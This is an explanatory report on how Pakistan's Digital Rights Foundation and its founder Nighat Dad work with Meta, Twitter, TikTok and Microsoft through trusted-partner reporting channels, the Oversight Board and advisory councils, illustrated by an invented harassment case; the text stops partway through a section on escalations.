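# Digital Rights Foundation and Nighat Dad as advisers and trusted partners to technology platforms

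## Who DRF and Nighat Dad are, and how platforms use outside groups

Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) is a women-led non-profit organisation in Lahore, Pakistan. It runs a helpline for people who face abuse online, gives some of them legal aid, and campaigns on privacy, free expression and the conduct of technology companies. Nighat Dad, a lawyer, founded DRF and is its executive director. Both also work with the companies. DRF sends urgent cases to several platforms through special reporting channels, and it reportedly belonged to Twitter's Trust and Safety Council. Dad has reportedly sat on councils at TikTok and Microsoft. Since 2020 she has also been a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews content moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. These roles differ considerably in what they let an outsider do.

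Dad has a master's degree in law from the University of Punjab and practised criminal and family law, according to CW Pakistan's *Nighat Dad Keeps Online Safety A Part Of The Common Narrative* (2022). She became interested in the internet while practising between 2007 and 2009. In an interview for Internet Monitor's *Toward a safe and open Internet in Pakistan*, she recalled that colleagues came to her for legal remedies against gendered violence and that she was angry to find no obvious ones. Pakistan lacked laws on online conduct, and she set up DRF in response. DRF wrote in its annual report for 2023 that it was "founded in 2012", but its *About us* page dates its work from 2013. Both may be right if DRF was founded some months before it began work.

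### The Helpline

DRF's helpline grew out of Hamara Internet ("Our Internet"), a training programme that taught digital safety to women and girls. Participants kept asking the trainers for help with abuse they were already suffering, so DRF opened the Cyber Harassment Helpline in 2016 (in December, according to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency). Earlier that year, the killing of Qandeel Baloch, a social media celebrity, had drawn worldwide attention to the link between online harassment and violence at home. The Truth International reports that the Dutch government supported the new helpline after giving Dad its Human Rights Tulip award. DRF has since renamed it the Digital Security Helpline because its staff now also handle attacks on journalists, activists and civil society groups.

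People can call a toll-free number five days a week, or write by email or social media. The staff help them recover hacked accounts, advise them on phishing and infected devices, and ask platforms to remove abusive content. They also offer counselling and explain how to complain to the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), the federal body that investigates online offences. DRF gives complainants legal help in person at the agency's offices in Lahore, Karachi and Islamabad. For others, it keeps a directory of lawyers who take such cases for free.

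*Annual Report Digital Security Helpline* (Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit, 2026) puts the Helpline's total caseload at 23,032 by the end of 2025. The Helpline took 3,012 new cases that year, 2,696 of them by telephone, and had another 776 follow-up contacts. Women accounted for 1,709 of the new cases and men for 1,279. The total covers requests for help of every kind, many of which have little to do with the moderation of posts. Financial fraud (672 complaints) and hacking (600) were the largest categories in 2025, ahead of threats (402) and image-based abuse (361). DRF made 221 escalations, or reports to companies through its special channels, that year, so work with platforms is a small part of what the Helpline does.

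### An ordinary photograph

An invented case shows where that part begins. Hina, a student in Lahore, posts a photograph on Instagram of herself at a family wedding, fully dressed and laughing. An anonymous account reposts it with a line of local slang hinting that she sells sex. Her relatives have seen it by the evening. Hina reports the post through the app, and Instagram replies that it does not break the rules.

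Sarwar and colleagues describe ordinary photographs that people circulate with suggestive captions, emojis or music to damage a woman's name. DRF counts this as image-based abuse, which it defines as any use, alteration or sharing of someone's images, explicit or not, without consent. One Helpline caller, a 41-year-old woman in Lahore, found that a former partner had posted her pictures on TikTok with defamatory captions. He had also published her phone number, and strangers began calling her. She complained to the NCCIA, but he kept posting from other accounts. Dawn Images reports similar testimony gathered by another Pakistani organisation, the Uks Research Centre, in which a rights activist said people had taken and edited her photographs and shared them with explicit captions.

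The fullest study of such images is Chayn's *Explicit Harms of Non-Explicit Images* (2026). Chayn, a non-profit that supports survivors of abuse, interviewed 64 people in Pakistan and the diaspora, 32 of them survivors. Participants described forced marriage, lost jobs and violence after pictures without nudity spread. A photograph beside a male classmate could be enough. They also said platforms dismissed their reports because the images were not sexual. DRF was a partner in the research, so the study is not fully independent of it, and 64 interviews cannot establish how often any of this happens. The interviews do show why a rule based on nudity would fail Hina.

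A rule against sexual harassment might still cover the caption if the moderator understood it. Anam Baloch (2026), who works for DRF, observes in *Digital Threats Against At-Risk Communities in Pakistan* that harassment in the country relies on coded language, local slang, and religious and political insinuation. Human or automated moderators who cannot interpret these are more likely to judge the abuse permissible, even when it is a clear threat. Baloch calls this "more of a context problem, rather than a language problem". An accurate word-for-word translation of Hina's caption might still look harmless. To see the insult, a reader has to know what the phrase implies about an unmarried woman and how her family is likely to interpret it.

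The distinction matters because a large company can fairly reply that it does employ people who read the language. Digital Watch's *WS #164 Strengthening content moderation through expert input* summarises a workshop at which Conor Sanchez of Meta spoke of more than 40,000 people working on safety and security, and of moderation in over 70 languages. If Baloch is right, such numbers do not settle the matter. Her evidence is the Helpline's casework, 76 survey responses and five interviews. It is good evidence that experienced people keep meeting the problem, but it gives no error rate and cannot be used to compare Pakistan with another country.

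Misreading a religious insinuation could do the most harm. Digital Rights Foundation recounts that in August 2023 a crowd of several hundred people in Jaranwala, a town in Punjab, burned dozens of churches and Christian homes after two Christians were accused of blasphemy, and that videos of the attack went viral. A moderator abroad may mistake a post that hints at blasphemy for a theological quarrel, when someone in Lahore would see a possible incitement to violence. Sarwar and colleagues, in their advice to companies, warn that poor knowledge of the context can also lead a platform to restrict legitimate speech. Platforms therefore have reason to want advice from people who know the place, apart from any wish to be seen consulting them.

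### Three ways of bringing outsiders in

**Trusted partners.** Hina's next step would probably be to call the Helpline, which can use a trusted-partner channel. This channel lets an outside organisation report harmful content to a platform's staff without using the form for ordinary users. Some companies use other names for it. The platform decides which organisations to admit. Meta says its programme has over 400 partners from 113 countries, including local charities, humanitarian agencies and researchers. Partners work from what callers give them and what they can find on the platform themselves.

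The Helpline uses these channels when the ordinary form is unavailable or hasn't worked. For Hina, staff would collect the links, explain what the slang means and describe the danger she faces at home. With that explanation, Instagram's reviewers might well take the post down, but they might also refuse, since a partner can only request removal. Sarwar and colleagues report that in several cases the platform rejected the first request or only partly resolved the problem, and staff then went back to argue the case further.

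It is hard to say how long she would wait. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* gives a median worldwide turnaround of 0.87 days for the second quarter of 2024. An anonymous partner quoted in Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023) described replies that took five months or never came. These accounts cover different periods, and a median can be short even when some reports wait for months. The slow cases are the most worrying for a woman whose relatives are already looking at the picture.

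In that same quarter of 2024, Meta's staff sent over 600 pieces of reported content for further policy review, up from just over 40 two years earlier. The company takes this increase as a sign that partners alert it to harms its rules do not yet cover. Hina's photograph could be one such case. But the channel gives DRF no power to punish the man behind the anonymous account or stop him from opening another. For that, Hina would have to go to the NCCIA, which has an office in Lahore, whereas 892 of the Helpline's cases in 2025 came from cities without one. Platforms can also close their channels. Sarwar and colleagues warn companies that suddenly removing partner channels or advisory structures can delay the response to urgent harm.

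**The Oversight Board.** If Instagram refuses both DRF's request and Hina's own appeal, she could turn to the Oversight Board, whose decisions on individual posts bind Meta. Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020) explains that the company picked four co-chairs, who worked with it to select the other sixteen initial members, including Dad. Under the Board's charter (2023), once those initial seats are full, a committee of the Board chooses candidates and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. Meta and the public may propose candidates. Meta cannot dismiss a member. The trustees can dismiss a member for breaching the code of conduct, but not because of how the member decided a case.

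The Board takes few of the cases people bring to it. Michael McConnell, one of the first co-chairs, told reporters that it would favour cases that could set a precedent. "We are not the internet police," he said, according to Dawn's *Digital rights activist Nighat Dad part of Facebook's 'supreme court' for content* (2020). A five-member panel considers each case and can read arguments submitted by the user. In 2021, according to Fortune, the Board had 90 days to decide, and the company then had seven days to comply unless doing so would break the law. The panel may also make recommendations about Meta's rules, but these are not binding.

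Hina's chances of a hearing would therefore be slim. If the Board did choose her case, perhaps to test how Meta treats photographs without nudity, and ruled in her favour, Meta would have to remove the post. The Board could also ask Meta to apply the ruling to copies elsewhere on the platform, which the company promises to do as far as is technically and operationally feasible. The post might not come down until three months after her family saw the picture. The Board has no authority over TikTok, so it couldn't have helped if the stranger had posted the picture there.

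The Board is better protected than other outside groups against a platform ending the arrangement. Its money sits in an irrevocable trust, whose trustees also approve its budget under the bylaws the Oversight Board (2025) published that June. But according to Lawfare, Facebook selected the individual trustees, and its first payment of $130 million was meant to fund the Board for six years. Meta cannot remove a member over an unwelcome ruling, but the Board still depends on continued funding in the long run.

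An **advisory council** is a group of outside experts or organisations that a company consults on its rules and products. The company invites the members and chooses what to show them, such as a draft policy or a planned safety feature. It is free to use or ignore their comments. Outside advice can influence policy. At the same workshop, Sanchez said that outside experts had helped shape Meta's policies on crises and human smuggling, among others, but the company was describing consultations on particular rules and did not mention a standing council.

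A council would do nothing about Hina's photograph, and its members would probably never hear of it. But a Pakistani member could argue that the rule on images should depend on consent rather than nudity, the change Chayn asks platforms to make. If the company agreed, a moderator who received the next such report would have grounds to act, even without fully understanding the caption. If it disagreed, the member could complain in public or resign. The company can dissolve the council whenever it chooses, as Twitter did in 2022.

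## Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, 2016 to 2022

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council existed for almost seven years before the company dissolved it in December 2022. It grew from about forty organisations and experts to about a hundred, all volunteers, who advised Twitter on harassment, child protection, suicide prevention and human rights. DRF was reportedly a member, but the evidence for this is thin, so the extent of its involvement is unclear.

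### DRF's reported membership

No member list naming DRF has been found, and neither has a date on which it joined. Twitter published the names of the first members in 2016 and later kept a page about the council on its website. Shahid (2022) reported in *Twitter disbands Trust and Safety Council*, written for the Pakistani news site Digital Rights Monitor, that Twitter had removed the page by the day after it closed the council. Shahid did not mention DRF as a member, although the site's readers would have known the organisation.

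In *Safety and survival on Twitter around the world*, published on 16 December, Dad (2022) counted the "recent dismantling" of the council among the changes that had made Twitter's old problems worse. She wrote that DRF's helpline had spent six years documenting and flagging harmful content on Twitter, which had given the organisation "a front-seat view" of the systems for protecting users. That description could fit a council member, but it could also fit any group that reported a lot of abuse, and Dad did not say that DRF had belonged to the council. Digital Rights Foundation's *December 2022 Newsletter* (2022) listed her article and announced that she had joined another outside body, the Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web, but did not mention a seat on Twitter's council.

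Some other members quickly identified themselves. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group in New York, called itself a "longstanding member" in a statement dated the day of the closure (CPJ (2022)). Civil Rights Defenders wrote in *Musk must take responsibility to ensure safety, freedom of expression* (2022) that it had been the only Swedish organisation on the council. DRF's silence is only weak evidence that it was not a member. People were threatening council members online that week, and several members would speak to reporters only anonymously. DRF, a women's rights organisation in Lahore whose staff already dealt with online abuse every day, had good reason not to draw attention to itself.

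The term "trusted partner" could also have caused confusion about DRF's role. Twitter used it for the members of its council in a 2021 post, and Meta uses it for its reporting partners. Somebody who heard that DRF was a trusted partner of Twitter could have concluded that it sat on the council, or the other way round. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to want a list of the council's members.

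Whether or not DRF had its own seat on the council, Dad had an indirect link to it through the Dangerous Speech Project. She has sat on the project's advisory board since 2016, according to World Movement for Democracy's *Nighat Dad (Pakistan)*. The project was among the council's first members, according to *New 'Trust and Safety Council' Is Twitter Version of 1984's Ministry of Truth*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason.

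### How the council worked

Twitter had 320 million users when it announced the council on 9 February 2016. The company said it wanted help striking a balance between "fighting abuse and speaking truth to power", and that the council's initial members were more than 40 organisations and experts from 13 regions. In a companion post for Australia and New Zealand, Twitter said the kinds of group it had in mind included researchers and safety advocates concerned with children, grassroots campaigns that used Twitter to build movements, and community groups with an acute need to prevent abuse, bullying or suicide. DRF would have fitted the last description well.

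Patricia Cartes, the employee who assembled the council, later told the Associated Press that Twitter wanted people around the world who could relay concerns about how a new policy or product might affect their communities (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022, *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council*). Executives regularly briefed members on rules and products in development. Members had no vote and did not review disputes over particular posts.

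If Twitter had drafted a rule against sexual insults and planned to enforce it with a list of English words, a Pakistani member could have pointed out that the list would miss the slang under Hina's photograph. Twitter could then have changed the plan or kept it, without having to explain its decision to the member.

After members called for a wider range of voices and deeper conversations, Twitter planned to divide the council into four groups from 2020, according to its *Strengthening our Trust and Safety Council*. The groups would cover safety and online harassment; human and digital rights; child sexual exploitation; and suicide prevention and mental health. Twitter would also convene temporary working groups that outside organisations could join, including one on dehumanising language, where it was broadening its rules. The council's web page later listed dehumanisation alongside the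 other four subjects, according to Axios' *Twitter disbands Trust and Safety Council* (2022), so the temporary topic seems to have become a lasting one.

Twitter said at the time that it wanted experts from countries not yet represented. If DRF did join, this expansion would have been a natural time, and either of the first two groups would have suited the kind of work it does. This is a guess, as no source places DRF in a group.

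The best measure of the council's activity comes from Twitter itself, which reported in its 2021 post that it had consulted the council on thirteen projects over the past year, early in their development, and that members' feedback had "directly informed" its approach to several products. Because the membership was split by subject, a given organisation may have been consulted on only a few of these projects. The thirteen may also include projects that Twitter did not change after consulting the council.

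Twitter published praise from members with the figure. One, writing about India, was pleased to belong to a team "which gets heard" and said that the company responded to feedback. Companies choose flattering comments for their own blogs, but members had been free to stay silent, and some spoke warmly of the arrangement even after it had ended, when they had nothing to gain from Twitter. One anonymous member told the Washington Post that the company was throwing away "years of institutional memory".

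Twitter also added an advisory group in 2021 to help write a framework for how the company developed and enforced its rules and handled appeals. This would have expanded the council's role from commenting on single products to advising on how Twitter governed moderation as a whole. Musk bought the company the following year.

### The critics of 2016

The council had drawn criticism within days of its launch. Andrew Puddephatt, who directed the advocacy group Global Partners Digital, gave the fullest criticism in *Just Another 'Black Box'?* (CircleID, 2016). He wrote that Twitter had apparently picked the members through a closed process and had not said whether it would publish what they did. He asked who would hold the council accountable and how people who felt unjustly censored could challenge its decisions.

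He also thought the membership was unbalanced because most of the organisations, apart from a few he considered excellent, worked in some way on restricting hate speech. Reason went further and found "virtually none" that it would class as free speech organisations. It suggested adding the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Foundation for Individual Rights, which campaigns for free speech.

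In 2022 sixteen former members wrote that the council "did not make decisions about specific posts or accounts", which answers one of these worries. If so, a user whose post Twitter had removed had a complaint against Twitter, and there was no council decision to appeal. Puddephatt could hardly have known this, because he was writing two days after the launch, from a press release he called "rather laconic".

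An adviser without a vote can still influence a rule that applies to hundreds of millions of people. Puddephatt was right to object that the public had no way of comparing what the members recommended with what Twitter did. The company partly conceded this in 2019, when it wrote that it had not done enough to tell outsiders about its meetings with campaigners and other organisations.

By 2022 the council included the Committee to Protect Journalists, the Human Rights Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit that has taken money from technology companies. All three have an interest in free expression. Without the successive membership lists, it is unclear whether they were a small minority, as critics had complained in 2016, or a sizeable part of a larger council.

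Puddephatt's remaining complaint bears most directly on Pakistan. The largest share of members came from the United States, and the rest came overwhelmingly from other rich countries. He pointed out that the authorities in many places use hate speech laws to prosecute dissidents and political opponents, and he doubted that American groups, used to very strong protections for speech, would appreciate the danger. The council needed organisations such as DRF, whether or not DRF itself was a member, because they see both sides of this problem. DRF's helpline asks platforms to take down abuse, while its campaigns defend people whose speech the state wants to suppress. DRF also studies moderation in languages that large companies handle badly, and in the month the council closed, DRF announced a paper on Facebook's moderation of Dari and Pashto.

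### The end of the council

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion on 27 October 2022. He soon said he would form a "content moderation council" to help with major decisions, then changed his mind. The existing Trust and Safety Council heard nothing from the company. Anne Collier, a council member and American writer on internet safety, called the silence "unprecedented" in NetFamilyNews' *Where did my Twitter go and other end of 2022 notes* (2022). Twitter repeatedly rescheduled the council's meetings. Axios reported that the company lost about two thirds of its staff over the same weeks, including many who worked on trust and safety.

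On 8 December Collier resigned with Eirliani Abdul Rahman, a campaigner against child sexual abuse, and Lesley Podesta, who represented a research centre at Western Sydney University. They said publicly that "the safety and wellbeing of Twitter's users are on the decline". Collier wrote that they had been moved most by new research from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and the Anti-Defamation League, two groups that campaign against hate speech. The research found that in the two weeks after the takeover hate speech had risen by 202 per cent against Black Americans and by 58 per cent against gay men. She also cited the loss of moderators and the return of accounts that Twitter had banned for abuse or threats. Musk maintained that hate speech had fallen by a third.

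Musk responded by writing that the members who had resigned had refused for years to act against child exploitation, which he called "a crime". Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder and former chief executive, said this was false. The council had included an advisory group on child exploitation. O'Brien and Ortutay note that its members included the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the main American clearing house for such cases.

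The accusation spread quickly because of who had made it. An account with a million followers said the three should go to jail, and Musk shared the post with his 122 million followers. When another user wrote that the three "should not be able to walk away", Musk replied, "Indeed. Shame on them!" Many of the people attacking them seemed to believe they were Twitter employees who had been in charge of protecting children. According to Collier, within 48 hours the three were receiving threats on Twitter, on other platforms and by email. Some members who had not resigned also received threats.

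Twitter had meanwhile promised the council a meeting. It had planned two, on 14 and 15 December, to suit members in different time zones, then moved them forward to Monday the 12th. It offered an "open conversation and Q&A" with staff, including Ella Irwin, the new head of trust and safety. Earlier that Monday, some of the remaining members wrote to demand that Twitter stop misrepresenting their role, because its false accusations were "endangering current and former Council members".

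Twitter dissolved the council less than an hour before the meeting. The email had the subject line "Thank You" and was signed "Twitter", according to the Washington Post's *Twitter dissolves Trust and Safety Council* (2022). The company wrote that it was reconsidering how to bring in "external insights" and that the council was "not the best structure to do this". Larry Magid, who ran ConnectSafely, a non-profit that advises families on internet use, told the newspaper that many members had been about to leave anyway.

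### What remained for groups like DRF

In the email, Twitter also told members that, for reports of abuse, their regional contacts at the company would remain "the best people to contact to escalate concerns", according to the fuller text of *Twitter dissolves Trust and Safety Council*. The Committee to Protect Journalists, which received the email, reported that Twitter would keep working with its partners through "regional contacts" and "bilateral or small group meetings".

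Twitter officially ended the council's collective advice but kept the route for urgent cases. Had Hina's photograph been on Twitter, that route would have mattered far more to her than the council, since it could have led to someone removing the picture. But it depended on having staff to handle the reports. The Washington Post observed that layoffs and resignations had gutted the trust and safety and policy teams, and Civil Rights Defenders reported that Twitter had shut down its human rights team. An organisation in Lahore might still have had a contact at Twitter to write to, but no one there to reply.

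Two days after the closure, sixteen former members condemned it in the *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), hosted by the Center for Democracy and Technology. They wrote that senior staff had assured them Twitter wanted to keep working with the council, but that the new owners had never consulted it as a whole. They blamed Twitter's leaders for spreading falsehoods that set off "huge levels of abuse" against the members who resigned. They also wrote that they had no "say" in the company's approach to illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. One of the council's groups advised on that subject, so they presumably meant that they could not make decisions.

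The sixteen signed only as former members, without giving their names. Civil Rights Defenders has said that it was one of them and that the other fifteen were also international organisations. No source says that DRF signed.

In an article two days later, Dad was less nostalgic about the old Twitter. She argued that the company had always spent far less on safety outside rich countries, and that the cuts had merely left American users "abandoned and ignored", as users in the rest of the world already were. DRF had seen incitement against feminists and journalists spread on the platform, and hashtags pushed by fake accounts trend for hours before Twitter acted. It had also seen women and transgender people find an audience there that they lacked elsewhere. Many users outside the West could not simply move to another service.

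Dad attributed the collapse to Twitter never having built transparent and accountable systems, which left Musk free to do as he liked. She asked whether other platforms had arrangements that would survive a change of ownership. Puddephatt had raised a similar concern in 2016, although he feared that the council would have too much unseen influence, while Dad was writing about weak safeguards. Both problems arose because Twitter had created the council voluntarily and made no binding commitments, which also allowed it to end the arrangement with a three-paragraph email.

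Cartes told the Associated Press that the closure meant "there's no more checks and balances". That overstates what a body without powers could do, though members saw plans early and could embarrass the company by leaving. Cartes also contrasted the council with Musk's habit of polling his followers before changing a policy. Musk did not create the outside panel he had promised in its place. *What's Going on With Twitter's Trust & Safety Policy?*, a Tech Policy Press article from the weeks after the takeover, reports that Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, hinted that Musk may never have been serious about the panel. There is no sign that the company, which Musk renamed X in 2023, has since created a comparable council.

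## Nighat Dad's reported seats at TikTok and Microsoft

TikTok created a safety council for Asia and the Pacific in September 2020, when Twitter's council was still active. Dad has reportedly sat on TikTok's council, but no statement from TikTok, DRF or Dad confirming this has been found. The evidence for her seat on a Microsoft human rights council is better, because a biography lists the seat and the year it began. Microsoft confirms that it has such a council, but not that Dad is a member.

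### The evidence on TikTok

*Introducing the TikTok Asia Pacific Safety Advisory Council* (Bettadapur, 2020), published on 22 September by TikTok's director of trust and safety for the region, named seven founding members from seven countries. Dad was not among them. The member from Pakistan was Jehan Ara, president of the Pakistan Software Houses Association.

Dad could have joined later, since TikTok said it hoped to expand the council. By March 2024 the members included Mona Magno-Veluz, a content creator from the Philippines, as Espina reported in *Empowering Safety and Responsibility* (2024). The Philippines had no one on the original list. But TikTok had spoken of adding people from "other markets in the region", and Pakistan already had a member, Ara. For Dad to join, Ara would have had to leave or TikTok would have had to accept two members from Pakistan. Either could have happened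 without a public announcement.

Dad's biographies do not settle the question. The most detailed list of her board seats, from the World Movement for Democracy, omits TikTok's, though it includes an Amnesty International council that she left in 2017. The page is undated, but it calls the Oversight Board "Facebook's", which suggests that it predates the company's renaming as Meta in October 2021. It may therefore be too old to include a later appointment. Tech Policy Press' *Nighat Dad* must be more recent, because it mentions her place on a United Nations advisory body on AI that dates from 2023. It lists that role and the Oversight Board but neither TikTok nor Microsoft, and the same is true of the few lines in Internet Governance Forum's *Nighat Dad*. Because these short biographies also omit the Microsoft seat, their omission of TikTok is only weak evidence that she had no seat there.

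Someone may also have confused Dad with Ara, another prominent Pakistani woman who works in technology, but there is no evidence of this. A dated list of members from 2021 or later could resolve the matter. Random Republika's *TikTok introduces the ‘Asia Pacific Safety Advisory Council’* (2020), a copy of the press release for the Philippines, gives the address of the web page TikTok had about the members. The only certainty for now is that Dad was not a founding member.

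### How the council was set up to work

TikTok planned for the council to meet its regional leaders every three months to discuss online safety, child safety, digital literacy, mental health and human rights. The members would then report what they had observed and submit formal recommendations, which could concern TikTok's worldwide rules as well as its regional ones. The company also wanted them to warn it of problems it had not yet noticed.

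This arrangement was more regular than Twitter's, in which staff consulted members on particular projects, but it gave members no more power. According to the release that Random Republika copied, TikTok promised to consider their recommendations, so it could still reject them. Bettadapur also did not promise that the company would publish the recommendations or explain why it had rejected one. Puddephatt's objection to the secrecy of Twitter's council therefore applies here too.

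The founding members had expertise in some of the subjects DRF works on. Nguyen Phuong Linh of Vietnam campaigned for the rights of women, children and people with disabilities. Seungwoo Son, a South Korean professor, specialised in internet law, including defamation and pornography. Anita Wahid of Indonesia fought online hoaxes and understood disputes over religious content. Ara's brief was "general content-related issues". She knew the Pakistani technology industry well, but Dad would have brought knowledge from years of complaints by people whom other users had abused.

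TikTok told Campaign Asia that it had deliberately chosen people with "strong independent opinions and the courage to challenge our thinking". Magno-Veluz's case shows that it also valued familiarity. She had helped TikTok launch a digital literacy programme in the Philippines in 2022, and Espina reports that this work strengthened her claim to a seat. A company has good reason to pick someone it knows is reliable from working with her before, but it may also end up with advisers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

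Magno-Veluz said that members offered recommendations and feedback, and explained their countries' sensitivities to policy teams elsewhere in the world. She said TikTok's own staff still did the "heavy lifting", while members assisted "in a consultancy capacity". She received no salary for the role and worked for the Autism Society Philippines. Her account appeared in a friendly profile that also quoted a TikTok manager, so complaints would be unlikely there. But it fits the council's original design, and she did not claim that the council decided anything.

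### Where advice could make a difference

Suppose the stranger had posted Hina's wedding photograph on TikTok. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with the state's attorney general in April, describes how the company would check the post. Software examines the image, caption and any sound before the post appears. It automatically removes the clearest violations, such as nudity, and sends doubtful cases to human moderators. If it finds nothing wrong, the post goes up.

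The image check would not flag a fully dressed woman laughing at a wedding, so TikTok would have to catch the post by its caption. TikTok compares text with lists of forbidden keywords and their variants, and uses language software to assess words whose meaning depends on context. If the lists did not include the local slang and the software did not detect the insult, Hina's relatives could see the post before any moderator did.

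A Pakistani adviser might recommend adding the slang to the list, but TikTok might then also delete a video in which a woman uses the same word to describe abuse she suffered. The adviser could suggest that TikTok send posts containing the word to a moderator who knows Pakistan instead of deleting them automatically. This would be slower but less likely to silence the victim.

There is no proof that the council has ever given such advice. TikTok says outside experts help with its keyword lists, but the example it gives is its fact-checking partners. It also employs specialists in local markets to update its detection rules, so it may already know some of the slang. TikTok moderates in more than 70 languages, although Baloch's point about context applies here too.

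### What the councils are said to have changed

In August 2024 TikTok announced another council of this kind, for sub-Saharan Africa, and said that since 2020 it had set up nine regional councils and one for the United States. TikTok (2024) called their insights "invaluable" in shaping its policies and refining its features, but gave no example of a rule or feature that a council had changed. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a misinformation researcher and member of the new council, praised the company for learning from other platforms and creating regional councils so early in its life.

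The 2026 filing is the best recent sign that the councils still operate. In it, TikTok wrote that it continuously consults its "regional Advisory Councils" and a youth council when it reviews its rules. The filing came from the joint venture that took over the American service in January 2026, and it does not specifically mention the Asia-Pacific council. It is reasonable to suppose this council still meets, but the filing does not prove it.

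Twitter reported consulting its council on thirteen projects in a year. There is no comparable figure for the Asia-Pacific council, and outsiders cannot trace any of its recommendations to a change in the rules. Even if a document confirmed Dad's membership, it would be hard to say what she had achieved there.

### Pakistan's bans

In July 2020, before the council began, Pakistan's telecoms regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), gave TikTok a final warning over videos it considered obscene and immoral. Dawn's *TikTok sets up council to allay concerns over content control* (2020) presented the council as a response to worries in Pakistan and other Asian countries that TikTok did too little to control content. Campaign Asia noted that officials in several countries, including Pakistan, also feared that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, might share users' data with Beijing.

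After the council was announced, Pakistan's regulator and courts still ordered four bans on TikTok within a year. The PTA blocked the app on 9 October 2020, seventeen days after the announcement, and restored it ten days later when TikTok promised to moderate in line with Pakistani law. In March 2021 the Peshawar High Court ordered a second ban, which lasted three weeks. The Sindh High Court ordered a third at the end of June but withdrew it within days. The PTA imposed the longest ban that July and lifted it on 19 November, again after assurances from TikTok.

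The council could hardly have prevented the first ban, since it was supposed to meet only once a quarter. The later bans show how little an advisory body can do when a government can switch off the whole service. TikTok had to satisfy the regulator to stay in the country, but it could ignore its advisers without risking a ban.

The authorities objected mainly to indecency, so their demands also differed from what Hina would need. A stricter rule on indecency might lead TikTok to remove a video that a woman had chosen to post of herself dancing, yet leave up a modest photograph that someone else was using to ruin her. A rule based on consent would keep the video and remove the photograph. A Pakistani council member would have had to explain this difference to a company under pressure to delete more.

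Relations with the regulator have since improved. Dunya News' *TikTok, PTA extend partnership to promote digital safety in Pakistan* (2026) reported in December that TikTok and the PTA had extended a joint programme to teach people to use online platforms safely.

### DRF's criticism of TikTok in 2026

DRF has publicly criticised what TikTok allows to spread. *Violation Even After Death*, which DRF published in September 2026, examined social media use after the rape and murder of seven-year-old Muntaha Zahra in Sargodha that June. DRF's researchers analysed more than 60 posts and comments on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. They found the worst material on TikTok, where more than 20 accounts devoted to the case were each posting at least four or five AI-generated videos a day. Some of the accounts were new, while others had switched from their usual AI-generated material to the murder.

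The videos used the likenesses of the child and the suspect, and many dramatised the crime or invited sympathy for the man. DRF had seen the same pattern in 2025 after the murder of Sana Yousaf, an internet personality, when users made deepfakes in which she appeared to say that the suspect in her murder was not to blame. The researchers urged platforms to strengthen moderation in regional languages, act on cultural nuances in abuse, and better protect women and marginalised groups.

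A sample of 60 posts cannot show how common such videos were on a service with over 65 million users in Pakistan, according to PTA figures cited by Digital Rights Foundation. But the harm is clear without a prevalence rate, since 20 accounts were exploiting a child's murder every day. TikTok's technical measures would only partly address this. In its 2026 filing, the company explained that it can automatically recognise AI-generated content from other platforms if those platforms attach a particular kind of digital record. This helps TikTok label videos as artificial, which might stop viewers from believing the scene was real, but the girl's family would still have to live with the video being online.

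An adviser may disagree with a company in public, so the criticism is not evidence against Dad's membership of the council. DRF also does not reject cooperation with platforms. Its newsletter *October 2026* (2026), which repeated the findings about TikTok, reported that Dad had called for "principled engagement with platforms" at the Mozilla Festival in Spain.

### The Microsoft council

The World Movement for Democracy lists Dad as a member of the "Microsoft Advisory Council on Technology and Human Rights (2019 – Present)". Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025) describes a Human Rights Advisory Council, which has existed since 2018 and consists of outside experts in fields where human rights and technology meet. These are probably the same body, because the subject matches and Dad could have joined in the council's second year. However, Microsoft's description does not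 name the council's members.

Microsoft says the council meets its senior leaders and advises them on risks, ways to reduce them, and opportunities to advance human rights. It says this advice has helped inform strategic decisions "at the highest levels of leadership". That would give members access to more senior people than TikTok promised its council, whose meetings were with regional leaders. But Microsoft, like TikTok, is describing the influence of its own advisers, and it does not connect them with a particular decision.

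The council's remit also extends well beyond content moderation. Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI services to businesses and governments, and its human rights work covers privacy, accessibility, labour and the sourcing of raw materials. In September 2025, it disabled some services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense after the Guardian reported allegations of mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft attributed the decision to evidence from an investigation led by an outside law firm and did not say whether it had consulted the council.

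Dad would have relevant experience with such questions. DRF works to hold the users and makers of spyware to account in South Asia, according to the Internet Governance Forum. However, a seat at Microsoft would not directly help Hina, because Microsoft does not run the app where the stranger posted her picture.

The council appears to be active. Microsoft wrote in its 2025 report, which its board approved that December, that the council "continues to convene", and IHRB's *Jen Herink* identifies a senior manager at Microsoft who leads the council's operations. Dad probably joined in 2019, but whether she still serves is unknown. The word "Present" in an undated biography shows only that she was a member when it was written, possibly several years ago.

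## DRF's trusted-partner channels and their results

Platforms usually answer DRF's escalations, so DRF can record the results, whereas outsiders cannot trace what an adviser changed at TikTok or Microsoft. The Helpline sent 221 escalations in 2025. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok resolved most of theirs, often within a few days, while YouTube refused many. Some replies took three months. DRF compiled these figures itself, and no outside body has checked them.

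### How an escalation works

The *Digital Security Helpline Annual Report* (Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit, 2026) explains that the Helpline escalates content that breaks a platform's rules and puts someone at serious risk. Most of the 2025 requests concerned image-based abuse, bullying, fake profiles, defamation, or lost accounts belonging to vulnerable people. Hina's case would qualify, since Instagram has already rejected her own report.

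Helpline staff would first look for a rule that the post breaks, which in Hina's case is most likely the one on bullying and harassment. Digital Rights Foundation's *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026), a comment filed with the Oversight Board, quotes Meta's promise to remove content "meant to degrade or shame" private individuals, including claims about their sexual activity. A caption hinting that Hina sells sex is such a claim.

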